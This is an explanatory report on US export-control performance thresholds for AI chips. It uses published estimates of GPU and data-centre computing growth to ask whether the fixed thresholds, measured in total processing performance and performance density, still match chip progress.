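# Do export-control thresholds for AI chips keep pace with the growth of computing power?

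## What the thresholds measure and what it means to keep pace

The United States restricts exports of the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), largely through performance thresholds. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, publishes these thresholds, and a seller whose chip reaches them needs a licence to ship it to certain countries, above all China. The present thresholds date from October 2023, when *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) replaced a year-old set after Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, had built products that fell just below it. Chips have kept improving since then, but the thresholds have not changed. Whether that is a fault depends on what the thresholds are supposed to keep pace with, and people who call them out of date do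 not all mean the same thing.

### Chips, clusters and licences

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw images in games. AI computation consists mainly of multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs suit this work because they carry out many such calculations at the same time. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits designed for these steps, called Tensor Cores. The first version could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock. That takes 64 multiply-accumulates, four for each of the sixteen entries in the answer.

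Developers of large models connect many AI chips into a cluster, usually at one site, to work on one task. Clusters matter more each year. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demanded by large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months, while the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chip doubles every 1.43 years. In the time chip speed takes to double, demand grows by a factor of three to seven, so developers have to meet the rest of the demand with more chips or longer runs.

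An export licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular sale. Whether a seller needs one depends on the chip and the buyer. BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 holds those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, and BIS treats Macau the same way. Groups D:1 and D:4 hold countries that raise concerns about national security or missile technology, many of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that sellers have again needed licences for all of these groups since 19 November 2026. BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect that day. It also extended the licence requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers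 will pass chips on. The requirement for those five countries doesn't apply to buyers with a US parent company if BIS receives certain reports. The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced.

In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reminded exporters, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that they also need a licence to sell to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company's own office is. When the requirement was new, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wrote that BIS would probably refuse to let Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, go to a Saudi subsidiary of China's Alibaba, but would probably approve it for the Saudi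 subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company.

### Total processing performance

The main threshold is a limit on total processing performance (TPP). BIS defines it under classification 3A090, the entry for AI chips on its control list. The entry appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) with this formula:

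TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed printed on the chip's datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. Chips handle several sizes, and the seller has to calculate the product for each and take the highest.

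The H100 can perform 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, or 989.5 trillion operations. Its TPP is therefore

2 × 494.75 × 16 = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

On 8-bit numbers the H100 runs twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, and its TPP is again 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, a chip does not gain TPP just by working on shorter numbers. Raw speeds are not adjusted in this way, and Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular industry estimate of GPU progress, for mixing 16-bit speeds with 4-bit ones, which gives a rate nearly double their own.

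TPP is calculated only from speeds on dense data. Nvidia's datasheets also list speeds for sparse data, where half the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern and the chip skips the zeros. These speeds are twice as high, so using them by mistake doubles the TPP.

TPP adds up the performance of all the processing units on a circuit board, as CSET explains, so a manufacturer cannot stay under the threshold by mounting several small chips side by side. It does not add up performance across a cluster, so 3A090 does not control a purchase of ten thousand chips that each fall just below the threshold.

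### The thresholds in force

Classification 3A090 combines TPP with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's die area in square millimetres. The area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors (in practice, a 16-nanometre process or finer) and excludes separate memory stacks.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
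| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

These numbers still apply. In the summary of its November 2026 rule, BIS lists changes concerning remote access, destinations, chip factories and the AI Diffusion Rule, but none to the figures in 3A090.

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so its density is irrelevant. For less powerful chips, density decides which paragraph applies, if any. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 and 300 square millimetres of silicon has a density of 6.7 and falls under paragraph a. With 400 square millimetres, its density is 5 and it falls under paragraph b, the lower band. With 700 square millimetres, its density is 2.9 and neither paragraph applies.

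CSET thinks BIS wanted this second measure, density, because officials feared Chinese companies would buy weaker chips in larger quantities. Cutting the TPP threshold to 1,600 would have addressed that, but it would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. Density separates newer, more efficient designs from old ones with the same total speed. The two measures also respond differently to progress, since joining two identical dies into one chip, as Nvidia has done since 2024, doubles TPP but leaves density unchanged.

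Chips in the lower band face lighter rules. Under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, a seller to China files with BIS at least 25 days before shipping and goes through what CSET calls an expedited licence. The same rules apply to chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is 4,800 or more. Below that figure, 3A090 does not cover them.

### How BIS decides on a licence

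When a chip reaches a threshold, the seller has to apply for an export license. BIS reviews applications for China under one of two policies. It either applies a presumption of denial, refusing unless there is a strong reason to approve, or uses case-by-case review, deciding each application on its merits.

Until January 2026, license applications to export chips covered by 3A090.a to China faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, often limits real programs before peak speed does. BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. Nvidia's H100 is also below both limits.

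There are now two TPP thresholds for China. A threshold of 4,800 determines whether a data-centre chip needs a full licence regardless of its density, and one of 21,000 determines whether BIS will seriously consider granting that licence. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

The easier policy has conditions. The applicant has to show that:

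- US customers will not wait longer for chips because of the sale;
- exports of the product to China and Macau will stay within half of what US customers have received, measured in aggregate TPP (the TPP of all the chips added together);
- no military user will get the chips or remote access to them;
- an independent US laboratory will test each shipment, if only by sample.

It also applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If a Chinese company wants the same H200 for a data centre in another country, the presumption of denial remains. A separate November 2026 control covers data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to Chinese and other D:5 customers. Applications under that control get case-by-case review.

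### How a threshold ages

A quantity that doubles every *D* years and stands at *x* today will stand at *x* × 2^(*t*/*D*) after *t* years. Setting this equal to a threshold *T* and solving for *t* gives the time until the quantity reaches the threshold:

*t* = *D* × log₂(*T* ÷ *x*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left, and multiplying it by the doubling time *D* gives the number of years. Suppose a company's best chip has a TPP of 1,200 and its chips improve at the 1.43-year doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. The threshold of 4,800 is four times as high, which is two doublings, so the company reaches it in 2 × 1.43 = 2.86 years.

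The formula can also estimate when chips passed a threshold in the past. For the H100, log₂(4,800 ÷ 15,832) is −1.72, and multiplying by 1.43 gives −2.5 years, so Nvidia's best chip should have crossed 4,800 about two and a half years before the H100 arrived in 2022. The A100, released in 2020 with a TPP of 4,992, matches that estimate. Estimates will usually be less accurate than this, because performance jumps with new chips every year or two and the formula describes only the trend.

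Because the time a threshold lasts grows only with the logarithm of its size, even large increases add little time. Doubling a threshold, whether from 1,000 or 100,000, delays the date when chips reach it by one doubling time of whatever it measures. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth doubles only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so the bandwidth half of the January 2026 test will go out of date much more slowly than the other half.

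### Keeping pace with what?

One possible standard is the best available chip, meaning the highest-TPP chip on sale in the United States. By this standard, a fixed threshold becomes stricter every year as chips improve. If performance doubles every 1.43 years, the best chip improves about elevenfold in five years, and a foreign buyer limited to chips below the threshold falls behind by the same factor. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the recent loosening of the rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. At the same doubling time, that is a cut from roughly six and a half years of chip progress to a little over two and a half.

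People disagree about whether the drift is a defect. A fixed threshold widens the United States' lead without any change to the rule, which suits those who want that lead to be as large as possible. But it also covers more and more ordinary goods. By 2023 a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, had already exceeded the 4,800 threshold.

Another standard is what China can make for itself. Here *x* in the formula is the TPP of the best Chinese chip, and *D* is the doubling time of Chinese chips, which may differ from Nvidia's. Once Chinese factories produce chips at the threshold in large numbers, refusing to sell American chips of the same performance withholds little from China and loses American companies the sales. If China can make such chips only in small numbers, it still gains a great deal by importing more. BIS already recognises a version of this argument in its rules on supercomputers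 and chipmaking, which provide for case-by-case review where a foreign-made product outside those licence requirements does the same job as the American one.

The remaining standard is the AI capability that the controls exist to withhold. In the November 2026 rule, BIS describes its target as computing power sufficient for "training or running of advanced SI models" that could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage or disinformation. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that a presidential order has put in place of AI.) The ageing formula can't directly measure this capability, which depends on the number of chips, how long they run and how much computing the model needs, as well as on each chip's TPP. A fixed threshold can fail by this standard even if no Chinese factory ever makes a chip that reaches it, because buyers can link more of the permitted chips or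 developers can learn to get the same capability from less computing.

These standards can lead to different judgments of the same threshold. Suppose the best American chip has a TPP of 40,000, China makes chips of 10,000 in volume, and a model that concerns BIS runs well on a few hundred uncontrolled chips of 2,000. A threshold of 4,800 is then very strict relative to the American chip, pointless given what China already makes, and too loose to keep the model from running on uncontrolled chips. Raising it to 10,000 would account for Chinese production but still wouldn't restrict the model. Lowering it enough to affect the model would block American sales of chips much weaker than those China already makes.

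## How fast single AI chips improve

Relative to the best chip on sale in the United States, a fixed threshold becomes stricter as fast as chips improve. Published estimates of how long chip performance takes to double range from 0.8 to 2.3 years. Over five years, a chip line that doubles every 2.3 years becomes 4.5 times as fast, and one that doubles every 0.8 years becomes 76 times as fast. Most of the difference between estimates comes from what is counted as progress. In total processing performance (TPP), the measure BIS uses, the doubling time is roughly 1.2 to 1.6 years.

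### Nvidia's data-centre chips since 2007

The doubling time of 1.43 years comes from Del Sozzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They collected data on 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs, from the Tesla C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They used theoretical peak speeds, mostly from Nvidia's own documents, because no benchmark covers all those years. They then fitted a straight line to the natural logarithm of each measure over time. If the line rises by β a year, the measure doubles every ln 2 ÷ β years. The 16-bit speed grew by 62.3% a year, so β is ln 1.623, or 0.484, and the doubling time is 0.693 ÷ 0.484 = 1.43 years.

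They then repeated the exercise with only the best chip of each year. They ranked chips by their average peak speed across 16, 32 and 64 bits, and considered only those whose release price they could find.

| Doubling time in years | All 102 chips | Best chip of each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| 32-bit speed | 1.67 | about 1.5 |
| Memory size | 3.29 | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 | 2.68 |
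| Release price | 5.03 | 3.39 |
| Power consumption | 15 | 8.45 |

For a threshold compared with the best available chip, 1.32 years is the better number. The full sample includes many modest chips, and 60 of the 102 draw between 200 and 300 watts because a standard expansion card can draw only about 300. The top chips have exceeded that limit, with their power consumption rising from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 in 2025. Some of their extra speed therefore comes from using more electricity, and customers also pay more for that speed.

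Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used the 32-bit speeds of those earlier chips instead. That is reasonable for measuring how fast a chip could run AI software. But TPP counts a 32-bit operation twice as much as a 16-bit one, so the early chips would score higher relative to later ones. By a rough calculation, this would lengthen both 16-bit doubling times by a little over a tenth, to about 1.6 and 1.5 years.

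### Why Epoch AI found slower progress

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, had earlier found much slower growth than the 62% a year measured at MIT. Rahman (2024) estimated in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that 16-bit speed grew only 36% a year.

Epoch AI's sample has more than 170 chips from many companies, including Google, Intel and Huawei, and it mixes data-centre products with gaming cards such as the RTX 4090. Epoch includes a chip if someone has trained a notable model on it or if a major cloud company rents it out for AI work. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this gives a lot of weight to chips that few people use. Their own sample, however, leaves out Google's chips, which Epoch ranks second in the world by volume. That omission matters less for export thresholds, because Google makes these chips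 mainly for its own data centres.

How each study treats Tensor Cores, Nvidia's matrix-multiplying circuits, probably matters more. Rahman leaves them out of the 16-bit trend and mentions them as a source of "additional improvements". Del Sozzo and colleagues use the Tensor Core speed for any chip that has them. They argue that ordinary and Tensor cores compete for space on the chip, so adding more of one kind leaves less room for the other, and a series that tracks only one kind misses this tradeoff.

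Two chips from Epoch AI's table show how much the measured growth rate depends on whether Tensor Cores are counted. Nvidia's P100 of April 2016 ran at 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100 of September 2022 runs at about 130 trillion on its ordinary cores and 990 trillion on its Tensor Cores. Speed therefore doubled every 2.5 years using the H100's ordinary-core figure, or every 1.2 years using its Tensor Core figure. BIS requires sellers to use the highest figure a chip can reach, so the Tensor Core speed is the right one for the thresholds.

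Epoch AI's more recent numbers are much closer to MIT's. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, reports that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, doubling every 1.5 years. It isn't clear that all of this growth is at constant bit length. The same overview says the H100 costs six times as much as the P100 and provides seventeen times the computation per dollar, which makes it about 100 times as fast. At 16 bits on dense data, it is only about 50 times as fast. The 100-fold figure works if one uses the H100's 8-bit speed or its speed on sparse data. If the 1.6-fold rate has the same basis, some of it comes from shorter numbers.

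Speed per dollar has grown more slowly than speed per chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that it grew 41% a year at 16 bits, doubling every two years, though they excluded about a third of their chips because they had no price for them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts growth since 2023 at 49% a year, a doubling every 1.7 years. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as customers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Buyers limited to chips below a threshold can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, at a cost that depends on speed per dollar.

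### Huang's law

The fastest estimate is Huang's Law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Merritt credits the magazine IEEE Spectrum with the name in *Heeding Huang's Law*. In the version Huang presented in 2024, AI performance rose a thousandfold in eight years, doubling every 0.8 years. It compares the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2016 with the B200's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second on sparse data in 2024.

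Sparse data and shorter numbers add little to a chip's score under the BIS formula. The formula uses dense speed, which is half of 20,000, and counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. That leaves a gain of about 130-fold, or a doubling every 1.14 years. This is still faster than the MIT trend because the comparison starts just before Tensor Cores arrived. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a set of slides by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, shows the best speed rising from 21 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 125 trillion on the V100 a year later.

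In a lecture at the National University of Singapore (*NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*), Dally (2026) also explained the sources of a 5,000-fold increase over twelve years, from about 4 trillion 32-bit operations per second in 2012 to Blackwell's 20,000 trillion operations per second. He attributed 32-fold to shorter numbers, threefold to better manufacturing, and twofold each to sparse data and to building one GPU out of two dies. The remaining factor of about 13 comes from complex instructions. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes energy, so a chip wastes less of it if each instruction triggers more arithmetic. The first Tensor Cores performed all 64 of their multiply-accumulates with a single instruction.

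One can go through the same list and keep only what raises TPP:

| Source of the gain | Raw speed | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (32 bits to 4) | 32× | 4× |
| Complex instructions | 13× | 13× |
| Manufacturing | 3× | 3× |
| Two dies in one GPU | 2× | 2× |
| Sparse data | 2× | none |
| Total | about 5,000× | about 312× |

The bit length fell by a factor of eight, which reduces the 32-fold gain to fourfold in the formula. A 312-fold increase in twelve years means a doubling every 1.45 years. In his older slides, Dally claimed a thousandfold gain between 2012 and 2022, which converts to a doubling every 1.43 years by the same method. Nvidia's marketing figure and the MIT study therefore indicate much the same rate of progress. The match is nearly exact partly by chance, and it would not be as close with a 2016 start.

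### TPP from the A100 to Rubin

The chips themselves give a more direct measure of TPP growth. The table lists TPP for the main Nvidia and AMD data-centre chips since 2020, calculated first at 16 bits and then, as BIS requires, at whichever format gives the highest result.

| Chip | Released | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP at 16 bits | Highest TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
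| Nvidia H100, H200 | 2022, 2024 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 2024 | about 1,300 | 20,800 | 20,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 60,000 (6-bit) |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 56,000 (4-bit) |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4,000 | 64,000 | 140,000 (4- or 8-bit) |
| AMD MI455X | 2026 | 5,000 | 80,000 | 161,000 (4- or 8-bit) |

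Some of these numbers depend on the version of the chip. The B300 figure uses the 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second that Del Sozzo and colleagues took from Nvidia's specifications for an eight-chip board. The figures in Nvidia's datasheet for a complete server work out to 13,500 per chip, which gives a TPP of 54,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* reported 15,000 at the launch, which gives a TPP of 60,000. The fastest version of the B200 reaches a TPP of 40,000.

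Tom's Hardware lists the MI355X at 10,000 trillion operations per second for both 4-bit and 6-bit numbers, so the 6-bit format gives the higher TPP. The table also lists 10,000 for 8-bit numbers, which would mean a TPP of 80,000, but the article's comparison with the newer MI455X implies that the MI355X's 8-bit speed is about half the listed figure.

Nvidia advertises 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for Rubin, but this is the sparse speed, and the dense speed is 35,000 trillion. On older chips, halving the sparse speed gave the dense speed. Doing that for Rubin would give 25,000 trillion and a TPP of 100,000 instead of 140,000. Anyone checking a chip against a threshold now has to look up the dense speed rather than halve the sparse one.

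AMD launched the MI455X on 23 July 2026, a little over six years after Nvidia released the A100. TPP rose 32-fold over that period, doubling every 1.24 years on average. TPP at 16 bits rose 16-fold, doubling every 1.55 years. With so few chips, the doubling time depends heavily on the end point. Up to the B300 in August 2025, the highest TPP doubled every 1.5 years, so the 2026 generation alone accounts for most of the apparent acceleration.

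The B200 has 2.3 times the TPP of the H100, mostly because what Nvidia calls one GPU is now two dies, each as large as the manufacturing equipment allows. Dally conceded in Singapore that Nvidia "kind of cheated a little bit" with Blackwell in this way. Per die, the B200's TPP is 18,000, only 14% more than the H100's. If the dies are of similar size, performance density, which BIS also measures, rose by only about 14% too.

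### What shorter numbers do to TPP

Halving the bit length usually doubles a chip's speed and leaves its TPP unchanged, as with the H100. The same is true of the A100 down to 4 bits. Slides for a talk at OC ACM, a chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery, list dense speeds of 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,248 trillion at 4 bits, both of which give a TPP of 4,992.

No physical law fixes the ratio at two, however. To multiply two numbers, a circuit has to combine every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the length. Dally estimates that a 16-bit operation needs a quarter of the energy of a 32-bit one. If a designer uses all the energy saved to run more arithmetic circuits, halving the bit length can more than double the speed, which raises TPP.

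The B300's 4-bit speed is 3.1 times its 8-bit speed of 4,500 trillion operations per second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 56,000 at 4 bits but only 36,000 at 8. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* describes the chip as 1.5 times as fast as the B200 at 4 bits and equally fast at 8 and 16 bits. Nvidia also cut back the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but AI does not.

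The B300's extra TPP helps only some customers. The chip is faster than the B200 for a company that runs its models on 4-bit numbers, but someone training a model in 16-bit numbers gets more memory and no more speed. The MIT estimate that the best American chip is 3.54 times as powerful as the best exportable one counts the extra TPP, since it divides the B300's 56,000 by the H200's 15,832. At 16 bits, the ratio would be 2.3.

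Rubin's 8-bit speed has caught up, so its 4-bit and 8-bit formats both give a TPP of 140,000, but its 16-bit arithmetic gives only 64,000. From the B200 to Rubin, the highest TPP grew 3.9-fold, while the 16-bit TPP grew 1.8-fold. AMD's MI455X shows nearly the same pattern. Chipmakers' shift of effort toward shorter formats accounts for most of the gap between the doubling times of 1.24 and 1.55 years.

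Defining TPP at one fixed bit length would avoid the problem, but developers are moving to shorter number formats, and a rule tied to 16 bits would miss a chip built only for 4-bit work. Under the present definition, a designer who wants as much 16-bit speed as possible below a given threshold should leave out any disproportionate speed in the shorter formats.

### Memory has started to catch up

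Recent Nvidia chips suggest that the bandwidth limit in BIS's January 2026 test, 6,500 gigabytes per second, will become outdated sooner than the slower long-run trend for all Nvidia chips implies. The A100 can move about 2,000 gigabytes per second, the B300 8,000 and Rubin 19,200, a doubling time of a little under two years. Tom's Hardware reported a higher figure for Rubin, 22,000, when Nvidia announced the chip in January. The B300 already exceeded the limit when BIS set it, and Rubin's 19,200 is almost three times the limit.

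Faster memory can make a chip more useful without adding to its TPP. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports a new index that combines raw speed with memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so the difference should come from the chips themselves and how customers connect them. TPP has therefore recently understated how fast the hardware improves, at least for running AI agents.

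### The roadmap and what could slow it

Both companies plan new chips for 2027. AMD has scheduled an MI500 series, according to TweakTown's *AMD's confirms Instinct MI400 series AI GPUs drop in 2026*. Nvidia's roadmap, as TechRadar described it in 2025, includes a system called Rubin Ultra in late 2027 with 576 GPUs and 5 million trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is about 8,700 trillion per GPU, half the speed of a Rubin chip today, probably because the roadmap lists each die as a GPU. If so, a Rubin Ultra die is no faster than a Rubin die, and Nvidia plans to make the chip faster by joining more dies in each package. A package of four would have a TPP of about 278,000.

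Extrapolating the trend gives a similar result. If the best chip's performance doubles every 1.24 to 1.55 years from 161,000 in July 2026, it would reach 322,000 between October 2027 and February 2028.

Beyond that, there are reasons to expect slower growth. People have predicted a slowdown before. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* recalls an industry executive's warning in 2020 that Huang's law might falter within a decade. This time, Dally's list makes it possible to check which sources of growth remain. Complex instructions contributed the most to TPP, a factor of 13, by cutting an overhead that once used twenty times as much energy as the arithmetic. On current chips, the overhead uses only 11% as much energy as the arithmetic, so eliminating it would gain about a tenth. Manufacturing gave only a threefold improvement in twelve years.

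Number formats are also close to their limit, with little or no room to go below the 4 and 8 bits now in common use, according to Epoch AI. This could slow the gains described by Huang's law far more than TPP growth, because shorter numbers increased raw speed 32-fold but TPP only fourfold. For a while, designers can keep speeding up 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic more than 16-bit, as they have done recently, but they will eventually run out of other circuits to sacrifice.

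Dally's 2023 slides list several ideas for further progress, including logarithmic number formats, better memory circuits and chips that skip more zeros. The last two might help customers a lot, but they would not raise TPP, because BIS counts only arithmetic on dense data.

Larger packages are therefore the most dependable way to raise a chip's TPP, but each added die needs power, memory and room in the package. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, ahead of the processor dies. A company short of both has to choose between making fewer large chips and more small ones. If it chooses large ones, TPP per chip keeps rising while performance density, the other measure in BIS's 2023 thresholds, stays about the same.

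## How fast AI data centres grow

The computing power of leading clusters grows faster than that of the chips inside them, because each new record cluster usually holds more chips as well as better ones. It doubled every nine months between 2019 and early 2025, while the best chip's TPP doubles every 1.2 to 1.6 years. Since August 2024, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months.

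### Leading clusters from 2019 to 2025

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 501 clusters that opened during those years. They searched the web, partly with an automated tool, and went through company announcements, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers and Epoch AI's list of notable models. For each candidate, they looked up the number and type of chips, the opening date, the owner and the location. To be included, a cluster had to be on one campus and reach at least 1% of the performance of the best cluster at the time. They tied the cutoff to the best cluster because hardware improves quickly. BIS's thresholds do not adjust in this way.

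The growth estimate is a trend fitted to the computing power of the 57 clusters that ranked in the world's top ten when they opened. Each cluster's computing power is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's advertised 16-bit speed on dense data.

| Leading clusters, 2019 to 2025 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 18 months |
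| Computing power per chip | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Electrical power needed | 2.0× | 12 months |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Computing power per watt | 1.34× | 28 months |

The number of chips and the performance per chip contributed equally to this growth, each by a factor of 1.6, which multiply to about 2.5. The growth per chip is almost the same as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia's products. A threshold on single chips applies only to the performance per chip.

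The estimate of 2.5 times a year has a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 2.7, but the choice of starting point can change the result by more than that. In January 2019 the leading cluster was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, with 27,648 of Nvidia's V100 chips. In March 2025 it was Colossus in Memphis, which Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) had built with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus had about 7 times as many chips, each about 8 times as fast, which gave it 57 times the computing power. That is growth of only 1.9 times a year. At 2.5 times a year, the gain would have been nearly 300-fold.

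Summit and several other scientific machines of 2017 and 2018 were far ahead of the trend that fits the later clusters. Pilz and colleagues aren't sure whether those machines were the largest of their day or whether their own data for the period have gaps. Either way, part of the fast growth after 2019 came from companies catching up with government laboratories and then passing them. The leading company-owned clusters grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, and the leading public ones by a factor of 1.9. Companies now own most of the computing power, so their rate is the better guide to later growth.

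### The largest data centre since 2024

Epoch AI has since tracked the record for computing power at a single data centre. It measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed on 8-bit numbers.

| Date | Largest data centre | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
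| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |

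Epoch AI fitted its trend in June 2026, before it could include the expansion of Colossus 2, and found growth of 3.3 times a year, or a doubling every seven months. Epoch says the fit uses ten past records but lists only nine.

The rise from 2.5 to 3.3 doesn't by itself prove that growth has sped up, because the two estimates cover different periods and different kinds of site. Pilz and colleagues fitted six years of top-ten clusters, while Epoch AI fitted less than two years of record holders, all from the investment boom that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to roughly 10 kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an operator or an owner of the hardware, even when no network joins them, so the largest data centre may contain several clusters that work on different tasks for different customers.

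The largest AI data centre by power capacity is not the largest by computing power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle first in November with 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the electricity its computing hardware can draw. Amazon built the Indiana site for the AI company Anthropic. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. Colossus 2 leads by computing power because it runs Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while Amazon mostly installs its own Trainium chips. Based on Epoch AI's June forecast of 820,000 H100-equivalents for New Carlisle, Colossus 2 gets about one and a half times as much computing from each megawatt as New Carlisle.

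The power record has grown more slowly than the computing record. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that it has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. The computing record has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, so computing per watt has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, close to the 1.34 that Pilz and colleagues found for earlier clusters.

Sites outside the United States are much smaller. Epoch AI estimated that Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei in northern China had 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, when the record was 470,000. Huawei's site at Horinger, which runs on Chinese chips, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. DayOne Nusajaya, a data centre in Malaysia, had 280,000 H100-equivalents in January, more than twice as many as Zhangbei.

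### More chips or better ones?

SpaceXAI's two sites show that the number of chips and the speed per chip still matter about equally. Colossus 1 had 200,000 chips in February 2025. Sixteen months later, Colossus 2 had about 440,000, each as fast as 2.5 H100s. The number of chips rose 2.2-fold and the speed per chip 2.5-fold, so total computing power rose 5.6-fold.

This split will be harder to interpret once data centres fill with Nvidia's Rubin chips. The Blackwell chips in Colossus 2 each count as about 2.5 H100s at either 8 or 16 bits, while a Rubin chip counts as 8.8 H100s at 8 bits but only 4 at 16. Replacing every Blackwell chip with a Rubin would raise the site's computing power 3.5-fold by Epoch AI's measure, but 1.6-fold for training models in 16-bit numbers.

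BIS's measure can give an even higher total, because three quarters of the chips in Colossus 2 are of the B300 generation, whose TPP is highest at 4 bits. Multiplying the site's H100-equivalents by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives an aggregate TPP of 17.6 billion. Adding up each chip's highest TPP gives about 23 billion, almost a third more.

### The world total

The largest site, Colossus 2, would hold only about 5.5% of the world's AI computing power, based on Epoch AI's estimate that chip designers had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The world total could keep rising even if every site in the table stopped growing, as long as companies built more data centres of the same size.

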